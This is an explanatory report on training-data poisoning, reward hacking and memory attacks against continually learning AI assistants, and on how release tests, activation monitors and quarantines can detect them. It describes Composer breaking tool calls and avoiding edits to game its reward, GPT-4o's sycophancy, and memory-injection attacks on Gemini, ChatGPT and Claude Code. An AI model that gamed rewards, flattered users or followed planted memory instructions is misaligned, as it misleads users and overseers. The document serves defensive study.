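Cursor's earlier post about Tab, its autocomplete model, helps explain what went wrong with Composer. In the simplified example that Jackson and colleagues give there, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

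0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore teaches Tab to show nothing when *p* is below 25%, as Cursor intended. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer, an agent that uses tool calls to read files or run commands, learned a similar unwanted way to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call in effect earned 0. Composer's actual rewards are not public, but with Tab's numbers, a valid attempt at a task with a 10% chance of success would earn −0.15 on average, which is worse than 0. Composer learned to break its tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

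A test suite that counts solved tasks might hardly register such a fault, because the model would probably have failed those tasks anyway.

The other fault was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Each question could be reasonable, since a vague request often calls for one, but nothing in the reward counteracted the habit, so the editing rate kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

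Such a decline can even look like an improvement in an A/B test. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 60 are easy and 40 hard, and they keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones. If the model edits every time, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard requests, they keep 64 of 80, or 80%. The share of edits kept rises by six percentage points, although the model does less work. Cursor does not explain how it calculates its figure, so this may not apply to Composer. An operator can guard against this by tracking how often the model edits as well as how many edits users keep.

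Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to exploit the reward "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible when users notice the fault and dislike it, as programmers would if their assistant stopped writing code, but users may never report a behavior they enjoy.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had such a fault. OpenAI had a fuller set of release tests than Cursor describes. OpenAI says it ran test sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, had experts talk to each new model, tested for serious harms, and finally gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test.

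Besides the new reward signal from thumbs ratings, the update included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also generally did well on the test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease, and it released the update. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

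OpenAI's A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured what the model had learned to maximize. Thumbs ratings were both one of the rewards in training and one of the results compared in the test. If people give flattering answers more thumbs-up ratings, training makes the model more flattering, and users then appear happier in the A/B test. A release test should therefore include some measures that are not part of the reward.

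*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being told that a business plan is brilliant and regret it months later, after a brief A/B test has ended. OpenAI's second, longer account adds that the memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A tester who always starts with an empty memory would miss such cases.

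OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began a 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

OpenAI's response was fast, but it depended on the change being large enough to notice and on some 500 million weekly users. OpenAI took two days to recognize the problem. In that time, Cursor at its fastest pace could produce nine or ten new checkpoints after a faulty one, each trained on conversations with the one before. Returning to the old version also presumably took the better memory and fresher data away from honest users, along with the flattery, because OpenAI had combined them in one model.

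OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests should help prevent a repeat of the same failure. Letting testers' judgment block a release is more useful against faults that no one has anticipated, though testers would not notice an attacker's changes if they were small enough.

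### What a golden set can detect

A golden set for a language model usually consists of prompts, each with a rule for grading the answer. Someone has to decide which of the model's many behaviors to test.

A test prompt can miss a fault even when it is close to one that triggers it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes such a fault in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model. The model almost always refused harmful requests, but it complied 7.6% of the time when the request also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Standard safety tests missed this because they present harmful requests without formatting instructions, which users add all the time. The fault came from mislabeled examples in ordinary training data.

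A deliberate backdoor is even harder to find. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behavior it triggers.

Attack A has no trigger, so its effect would appear in answers to ordinary questions, but only as a small change in how often those answers favor one product. Suppose the poisoned ratings raise the model's rate of favorable answers from 50% to 52.5%, the same as the shift in the ratings themselves. A tester would need about 3,200 answers from each of the two checkpoints for that difference to equal twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). Testing 1,000 kinds of products that thoroughly would take 3.2 million answers per checkpoint. An alarm set at two standard errors would also produce nearly 50 false alarms alongside any real one.

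An attacker can get past this gate without more accounts by choosing a subject that the golden set doesn't cover or by keeping the change small. The gate burdens honest users less than a filter does, because nobody loses a contribution if the update passes. But if it fails, the operator may have to discard everyone's contributions to it.

### Many small updates that each pass

Frequent releases make small changes harder to catch. Suppose the current checkpoint scores 90% on a golden set of 1,000 questions, and each update lowers the model's true score by 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1.3 points if their results vary independently, so the tester can't distinguish a 0.2-point drop from chance. Detecting it reliably after one update would take at least 180,000 questions. But after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's fastest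 pace, the model would have lost 4 points. Comparing it with the checkpoint from four days earlier would show that drop clearly with the original 1,000 questions.

Giving both checkpoints the same questions reduces the noise, because they will agree on most answers. Comparing against an older checkpoint still helps, because the decline adds up over updates while the noise in a comparison between two checkpoints stays about the same.

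Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the errors of successive approval tests can accumulate until the tests no longer protect against gradual deterioration. For example, if one update in ten is harmful and a test stops 80% of the harmful ones, about 35 harmful updates would pass in a year at 34 updates a week. In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate over the whole series of updates. Policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes.

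The 2020 paper notes that those guarantees assume the data's distribution stays the same. Users of a code editor adopt new libraries every month, so a golden set written last year increasingly tests old knowledge. The operator can add new questions and still compare the two models fairly by keeping the old checkpoint, not just its score, and running it on the new questions too.

An operator should therefore compare each new checkpoint with both the previous one and a trusted one from weeks or months earlier, much as the network monitor uses two baselines. Someone also has to decide which differences from the older checkpoint were intended.

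### Predicting a shift from the training data

Testers would know better what to look for if they could predict how a batch of data will change the model. One approach uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between the average activations for responses that show a trait and the average for responses that show its opposite. The vector for sycophancy, for example, points from the activations of frank answers toward those of sycophantic ones.

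According to Xiao and Aranguri, Chen and colleagues found that the position of training data along these vectors correlated strongly with how the model's personality changed after training. Before training on user-rated answers, an operator could therefore check whether the answers users rated up lie further along the sycophancy vector than those they rated down. This check covers only traits for which someone has made a vector.

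Xiao and Aranguri's own method can also reveal faults that no one has named. For each pair of answers in the training data, they calculate

*v* = average activation for the preferred answer − average activation for the rejected answer

This is roughly the direction the pair pushes the model. They calculate a similar vector for each test prompt where the model's answer changed during training. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the pair probably contributed to the change. Grouping prompts and pairs by this similarity revealed the formatting fault in OLMo 2, although a person still had to examine the groups and recognize the problem.

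They then removed the 30,000 most suspicious of the 378,341 pairs and trained the model again. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 7.63% to 2.86%, compared with 6.67% after removing 30,000 random pairs. Several models had written the answers in the data, and four of them were overrepresented among the pairs that a variant of the method ranked as most suspicious. Removing everything from those four reduced compliance further, to 1.17%. This is encouraging for gates that group data by source, but each of the four had supplied a lot of data, and an account with five ratings would be much harder to single out.

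The same method failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO training. Only 11 of the about 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. Preferred answers agreed with the user's view no more often than rejected ones.

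The change arose because, in much of the data, a large model had written the preferred answers and a small model the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic by the same measure. When the researchers reversed the labels on these pairs, training reduced the rate to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made no real difference, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset. A gate that examines items one at a time would therefore have missed the problem, but a simple test of the finished model showed it at once.

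The full effect needed at least 75,000 pairs, so an attacker could not reproduce it with 250 ratings. But millions of honest users who share a preference could supply that much data, and a preference for agreeable answers may be one example.

Predicting side effects in general is still unreliable. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show one of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Some side effects were unexpected, such as cooperation training making models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Running the same training on other models predicted side effects best, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. Simply instructing the model to show the trait gave a correlation of 0.58, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model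 in late 2026, reached only about 0.35.

Based on these results, an operator could try an update on a smaller model first. But the tests have to cover traits that seem unrelated to the data, and Hunter and colleagues conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict".

### Reading a shift inside the model

Persona vectors can also be used on a checkpoint after training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The monitor uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence.

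For each trait they found a direction *d* in the original model's activations, scaled to length 1. They then gave every checkpoint 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations *h*, and calculated how far it had moved along each direction:

change in trait = *h*(checkpoint) · *d* − *h*(original) · *d*

A small statistical model converted the seven changes into a predicted rate of bad answers, and the monitor flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%. Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, trained on data that was new to the monitor. In behavioral tests, 217 of these checkpoints were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were bad.

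| Directions used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven safety-related traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The monitor missed 36.9% when it used seven unrelated style traits, such as humor and formality, so the choice of traits mattered. Its alarms usually came at the checkpoint where the bad behavior crossed the limit, not earlier. Its main benefit is that it takes little compute to run on every checkpoint, even when a new one is released every five hours, and operators can use its alarms to decide when to run slower behavioral tests.

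The low error rates depend on calibration with examples of dangerous training. When the researchers withheld most of those examples, the monitor missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger model it had not been calibrated for, it missed all of them, and recalibration reduced that to 16.4%. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not make it reliable. This matters for slow poisoning, because an operator who compares each update with the latest checkpoint may be starting from a model that has already shifted. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors.

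Other methods compare the weights directly. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the original model's weights from the trained model's and extracted the strongest patterns in the difference. These patterns corresponded to newly learned behaviors. Without access to the training data, they found signs that commercial models had been trained on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. An operator could use this method to compare the latest checkpoint with one from months ago. Attack A would probably still escape detection, since a slight preference for one product is unlikely to be among the strongest patterns in months of legitimate training.

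### Rules for systems that keep learning

Cursor and OpenAI designed their own release tests, but manufacturers of medical software need a regulator's permission to sell their products. The approval system was built for fixed products, so it is poorly suited to a model that keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI in medical devices, and the final version is dated August 18, 2025.

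A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can later make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one.

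This arrangement would help with the problem of the old checkpoint. If a company writes down in advance what an update should change, it can treat any other difference as a warning. To prevent bio-creep, the plan could also require each update to match both the version the FDA originally authorized and the latest one. However, the guidance is not legally binding. The law firm Knobbe quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

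The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data.

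These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 had moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An ordinary chat assistant or code editor would usually not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not require OpenAI or Cursor to test most of their updates for poisoning. Article 15 also does not prescribe any particular gate, such as a golden set or a comparison with an old checkpoint, so the developers it covers will have to show that the measures they chose were appropriate.

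## Holding data back before use, from Wikipedia snapshots to software packages

While new data is in quarantine, before a system learns from it, users may report a problem, the operator may ban the account that sent the data, or an updated filter may recognize something an older one missed. The value of waiting depends on how likely a bad item is to be discovered during the quarantine.

### Bad edits in Wikipedia's snapshots

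The best-documented case is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many language models train on. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes snapshots of all its articles. If a snapshot includes a bad edit, every model trained on that snapshot is trained on the edit, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later.

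Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison in this way. At the time, English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and software copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the software would copy a given article. Because they did not know the exact copying times, they conservatively assumed an error of an hour. About 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than an hour.

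An attempt fails if the edit comes after the software has copied the page, or if a volunteer reverts it before then. Allowing for both, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots ran on a more predictable schedule. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures. However, the estimate counts only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after a reversion.

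Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day. Since volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24), as long as the attacker did not use Sybil accounts to restore the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. About 50% of the reversions happened within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute one. The researchers acknowledge that neither remedy helps against edits that look valid to a human reader.

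In January 2026, Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, stopped producing mid-month snapshots, so an attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two (Wikimedia, 2026). It also introduced new export files that take recent changes from a stream of edit events, so the 2023 timing estimates may not apply to them. But the older system still produces the file of current articles and templates, which is a natural choice for training data. Wikimedia did not mention a random order or a holding period in its January announcement.

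Ratings and memories have no such community of volunteers. Every reader can see a bad Wikipedia edit while it waits, but probably nobody will read a rating in a company's database. A bad rating also harms nobody until a model learns from it, so users have nothing to complain about during the quarantine.

### Waiting periods for new software packages

Programmers build software from packages, reusable code that they download from public registries. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. Many of these tools now offer a cooldown, a setting that makes them ignore a new version until it has been public for some time.

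According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of them. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, now waits three days by default before proposing an upgrade, and the security company Snyk waits 21 days. Ten attacks is a small sample, though, and it leaves out any that nobody has discovered.

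*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns rely on other people installing the new version first and getting hacked. Security companies can find some malware without a victim by scanning new releases, but Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes that scanners detect a malicious package only if they have rules for the signs it shows. The objection is stronger for ratings, because if every rating is held back, no model is trained on them early enough to expose a problem. An operator could address this by immediately training an internal test model on the held ratings and examining how it changes.

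A week's wait may not deter a patient attacker. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, as a long-term campaign to pressure the maintainer into handing over access. An attacker that patient would probably also try to hide the malicious code for longer than a week.

### Kaspersky's quarantine for suspect mail

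Cooldowns delay every new version, but an operator can instead delay only suspicious items. *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev, 2020) describes how the security company Kaspersky does this with email. An ordinary spam filter judges each message once, on arrival, and often misses spam that it would recognize after its next update. DeepQuarantine examines the technical headers of messages that have passed the filter and holds the suspicious ones in a separate folder. Kaspersky meanwhile processes other mail and writes new rules, and the updated filter then scans the held messages again.

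In a test on 40 million messages, about 40% of them spam, DeepQuarantine flagged 82.3% of the spam, and 99.8% of the messages it flagged were spam. At those rates, it would have delayed about one legitimate message in 900. During four weeks of real use, it caught as much as 30% of the spam that Kaspersky had previously missed, according to the company's internal tests.

Selective quarantine barely inconveniences honest users, but it depends on a suspicion score, so an attacker whose items look ordinary avoids the wait. DeepQuarantine also learns from the mail it processes. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how Kaspersky's researchers poisoned a copy of the model so that it would quarantine all mail from one chosen company. This worked when poisoned messages made up more than 5% of the training data, or over 5 million in a set of 100 million. When the poisoned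 messages also carried a timestamp matching the day of the model's release, 0.1% was enough.

The usual accuracy measures did not reveal either attack. Kaspersky then detected both by comparing the distributions of the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail. But when the researchers set the timestamp a year ahead, no test before release revealed anything. A quarantine of a few weeks would not have helped either, because the effect was not due to appear for a year.

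### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that someone discovers a bad item at a constant rate of *h* per day. The chance of discovering it during a delay of *d* days is then

1 − *e*^(−*hd*)

| Discovery rate *h* per day | Caught in 7 days | Caught in 30 days | Delay needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | nearly 100% | 4.6 days |
| 0.23 (matches 8 of 10 package attacks in a week) | 80% | 99.9% | 10 days |
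| 0.01 | 7% | 26% | 230 days |

The formula overstates how many bad items a long delay catches, because some items are much harder to discover than others. Half of the Wikipedia reversions happened within five minutes. If reversions had continued at that rate, about one bad edit in 4,000 would have lasted an hour, but 32% did. Volunteers remove obvious vandalism almost at once and take far longer to remove the rest. These figures also exclude edits that nobody ever noticed, which are the kind a careful attacker tries to make.

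Attack A's ratings are hard to discover because each one chooses between two acceptable answers. Even at a discovery rate of 0.01 per day, which may be too high, a seven-day quarantine would remove only about 17 of the 250 ratings. The attacker could replace them with 18 more ratings from four more accounts, which would cost about $2 at 50 cents per account.

The operator's chances are much better if discovering one account exposes the others. Suppose the operator discovers each fake account at a rate of 0.01 per day, and any one of them leads to the other 49, perhaps through a shared payment card. If all 50 accounts exist from the start, the rate for the whole group is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 per day. The operator then has a 97% chance of finding the group within seven days, before the first poisoned rating leaves quarantine. If the attacker keeps the accounts properly separate, the chance falls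 back to 7% for each account.

When the operator bans an account, it can also discard any of that account's ratings still on hold. Each of attack A's accounts submits one rating every 20 days, so a seven-day quarantine would hold at most one rating per account. If the operator banned all 50 accounts late in the campaign, it could discard about 17 ratings with a seven-day quarantine and 75 with a 30-day one, but the model would already have learned from the earlier ratings.

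A longer hold also lets the operator compare more items before using any of them. Attack A raises the share of favorable ratings for its product by 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves that share by 2.7 points over seven days, which hides the attack, but only by 1.3 points over 30 days, which makes the attack's effect nearly twice the normal variation. Without a quarantine, the operator could calculate the same statistic only after the ratings had changed the model.

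A one-month hold would gather all five statements from attack B, and a reviewer might notice that they all concern the same supplier's invoices. But a purchasing department would have little use for an agent that has to wait a month before using anything it learns. The company could instead hold only the notes that affect payments.

### Guarantees based on when poisoning began

An attacker can open more accounts and send more data, but can't make that data arrive at an earlier date. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses this to derive a guarantee that holds for any number of poisoned items, unlike the guarantees based on the number of users. The guarantee requires reliable timestamps, which an operator can record when the data arrives.

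"Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning" measures an attack by its earliness and its duration. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned item to the last. The paper's defense, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. An attack that began five months ago can affect only the five newest models. Suppose 24 models vote and the 19 older ones favor one answer by 14 to 5. Even if all five newer models vote for the other answer, the result is 14 to 10, so the attack fails however much data the attacker sent.

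Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could prove for a sizable share of the test headlines that no attack begun within the previous 8 to 11 months would change the answer. They could prove the same for attacks lasting at most 6 to 9 months. The operator has to train only one new model a month because the older ones remain in use, but every question requires 24 votes.

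Attack A lasts 100 days, so it could affect at most five of the monthly models. That could change the result of a vote as close as 13 to 11, but not overturn a clear majority. An attacker who continued for two years could affect all 24 models. The guarantee covers classifiers, and extending it to a chat assistant's free text would be as hard as extending voting among models trained on different users.

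### The cost of waiting

Holding data back makes a model less current, which does more harm in some subjects than in others. Wang and Feizi found that a model trained on the latest month of headlines correctly classified 59.00% of world news, while one trained on the latest 12 months got 25.56% right. For travel, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.30% to 62.26%. These results suggest that an operator could hold travel ratings for a month with less harm than ratings about current events, although the evidence is indirect because a quarantine removes new data rather than adding old data.

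Holding data back also delays corrections. The skeptical blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that people who delay updates wait longer for bug fixes and security patches. Dependabot lets security updates skip its cooldown for this reason. An operator could make a similar exception for urgent corrections to an assistant, but attackers would then try to make their poisoned data look urgent, so someone would have to verify each exception.

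A long quarantine is hardest to combine with training on the current model's own outputs, which is how Cursor trains its coding model. Developers can adjust for older answers by weighting each one by how likely the current model is to produce it relative to the model that wrote it, but these weights become extreme for long answers. If the current model gives each of an answer's 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the whole answer's weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. A few such answers could dominate an update. A 30-day quarantine is much less of a problem for a developer that retrains only every few months, since most of its ratings already wait that long.

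## Asking users to review what an assistant remembers

Users can check an assistant's memory, much as volunteers check Wikipedia. They know their own preferences and often their company's suppliers, so they can recognize some false entries that a filter would accept. Their review works as a gate only if the assistant shows them entries before those entries do any harm, and in a form they can judge.

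### Notices, approvals and lists

An assistant can tell the user after it saves a memory, ask for approval before saving one, or keep a list of memories that the user can check at any time.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, gave users a list of what it had saved and, according to Popular Science, showed a small "Memory updated" message whenever it saved something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, in which a background process combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. Users review the result on a summary page, where they can correct or dismiss details.

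OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details, and that the sources displayed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Some users can switch back to the older list of separate entries. The page does not describe any step where users approve a memory before ChatGPT stores it.

The other large assistants also rely on lists. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users can find, edit and delete what Gemini has saved, and a label usually appears under answers that used it. Google now also has a help page on managing a "memory summary". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that since August, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude have been able to see everything it remembers, organized by topic. By default, Claude stores nothing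 about subjects such as health or religion. According to Microsoft (2026), users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can view and delete saved memories, but reaching the list takes seven menu steps.

Of the three designs, only approval keeps a bad entry out of memory. A notice arrives after the entry is saved, though a user who sees it can delete the entry before the assistant relies on it. A list helps only if the user opens it, but it shows many entries together, which notices and approval requests normally don't.

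A summary written in the background is harder to review because there may be no single memory write to announce or approve. The summary could still help against attack B if it combined the five statements into one sentence about skipping an invoice check, which an employee might question. But it might also not mention the invoice check.

### Consent given for something else

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a test in which he planted false memories in Gemini. He explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* that Gemini generally does not save memories while it processes an outside document. His document got around this by telling Gemini to end its summary with a question and save the memories once the user replied. When the user typed "yes", Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth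 was flat.

The user could see the planted instruction in the summary. Gemini also showed a clear indicator with a link to the list, but only after it had saved the entry, and the user had agreed only to hear more about Albert Einstein. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger reported no fix in the post, although Google's product team had not ruled one out.

Rehberger recommends that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before it saves a memory. The request would have to show the entry and have its own button, since a "yes" typed into the chat could be an answer to a different question.

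Even a proper approval button doesn't protect an assistant's memory if the user is approving something other than the memory change. Researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, demonstrated this in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their test, a user asked the agent to set up a software project and agreed when it offered to install the packages the project needed. During the installation, a script overwrote the agent's memory files for all the user's projects. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the project's source code and gave no warning.

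The Cisco team named the attack MemoryTrap. One of its members stresses in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* how normal the approved step looked. The user had approved an installation and never saw a memory entry. An approval step in the agent's save function would not have helped, because the script wrote to the files directly.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives a poisoned note less authority over the agent but does not stop such scripts from changing the files. According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that scripts running under the user's account can change memories by design, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

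Both of these were tests, but Microsoft found companies doing something similar to the public. Their websites and emails had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's own assistant with a prompt filled in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to keep its advertising copy in memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and free software had made the buttons easy to add.

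A visitor could have read the prompt by hovering over the button, but few people inspect a link that offers a summary. Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Its protections for Copilot include blocking known patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content.

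IT Pro may still be right that criminals do not yet use memory poisoning widely, but advertisers have clearly started. Fifty prompts is a small number, though it excludes buttons whose links never appeared in an email. Like the attacker in attack A, these companies want an assistant that favors their product. A per-user cap does not stop them, because they target one user at a time and need no fake accounts.

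### What a reviewer can tell from an entry

Some entries are obviously wrong to anyone who reads them. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a 2024 test on the ChatGPT app for Mac, in which Rehberger used a web page to plant an entry in ChatGPT's memory. The entry made ChatGPT send everything in the user's later chats to an attacker's server. The user saw nothing unusual in the chat because the data left through an invisible image, but the memory list would have contained an instruction that no user would have written.

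OpenAI had closed Rehberger's first report, about false memories in general, as a model safety issue, not a security issue. After he demonstrated the data theft, OpenAI blocked that route for stealing data in September 2024. Web pages could still write to memory at that time, so an attacker could keep planting entries that looked less suspicious.

Users can easily catch a false personal fact, such as the wrong age. It is harder for them to catch a false memory like "This company is a trusted source," because they did visit the company's site, may have liked an article there, and may not remember whether they asked the assistant to save anything.

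A user reviewing saved memories can't tell from the text alone whether a plausible supplier name is correct. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 article by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel page whose hidden text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a useful fact, and when the user's flight is canceled a month later, it recommends the fake provider. An employee reviewing the entry would have to look up the company's real provider to know that it was false.

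Faizan's demonstration is a short program that simulates an agent by matching fixed text patterns, without a language model. It makes the attack easy to follow, but it doesn't show how often a real assistant would save such an entry, and it didn't reveal a product flaw that a vendor had to fix.

Attack B is even harder for users to catch, because all five statements can be true. One might be that the supplier's invoices usually arrive in the first week of the month, and another that the last three matched their orders. An employee who gets five separate approval requests over a month has no reason to refuse any of them. Laundering makes this worse by hiding where the notes came from.

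Suppose the employee nevertheless has a 5% chance of refusing each planted statement. The chance of refusing at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One refusal would stop an attack that needs all five statements, at least until the attacker sends another document. If four statements are enough, the employee has to refuse at least two, and the chance of that is about 2%.

### The work of reviewing 50 notes a day

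If an agent makes 50 memory writes in an eight-hour working day and asks for approval each time, it interrupts its user about once every ten minutes. The total time depends on how carefully the user checks each write. Fifteen seconds is enough to read a short note and click a button, while looking up a supplier might take two minutes.

| Daily writes | At 15 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
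| 50 (one agent) | 12.5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10,000 (200 agents) | about 42 hours | about 333 hours |

A company with 200 agents would need the equivalent of five full-time reviewers if each review took 15 seconds, and more than 40 if each took two minutes.

The reviewer also gets little practice at spotting planted notes. One agent makes 1,100 writes in a month of 22 working days. If five of them belong to attack B, the reviewer sees 219 legitimate notes for every planted one. Someone who approves everything without reading is right more than 99.5% of the time, and nothing in the daily work corrects that habit.

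Security writers expect users to stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, claims that users rarely notice Gemini's indicator during normal conversation. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* claims that many users never look at their assistant's memory settings. Both claims are plausible, but neither article gives figures.

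Rehberger and the Cisco team acted as the users in their own attack tests, so the tests don't measure how often an ordinary user would have noticed the indicator or refused the installation. Neither they nor Microsoft nor Faizan measured how accurately people distinguish true memory entries from false ones.

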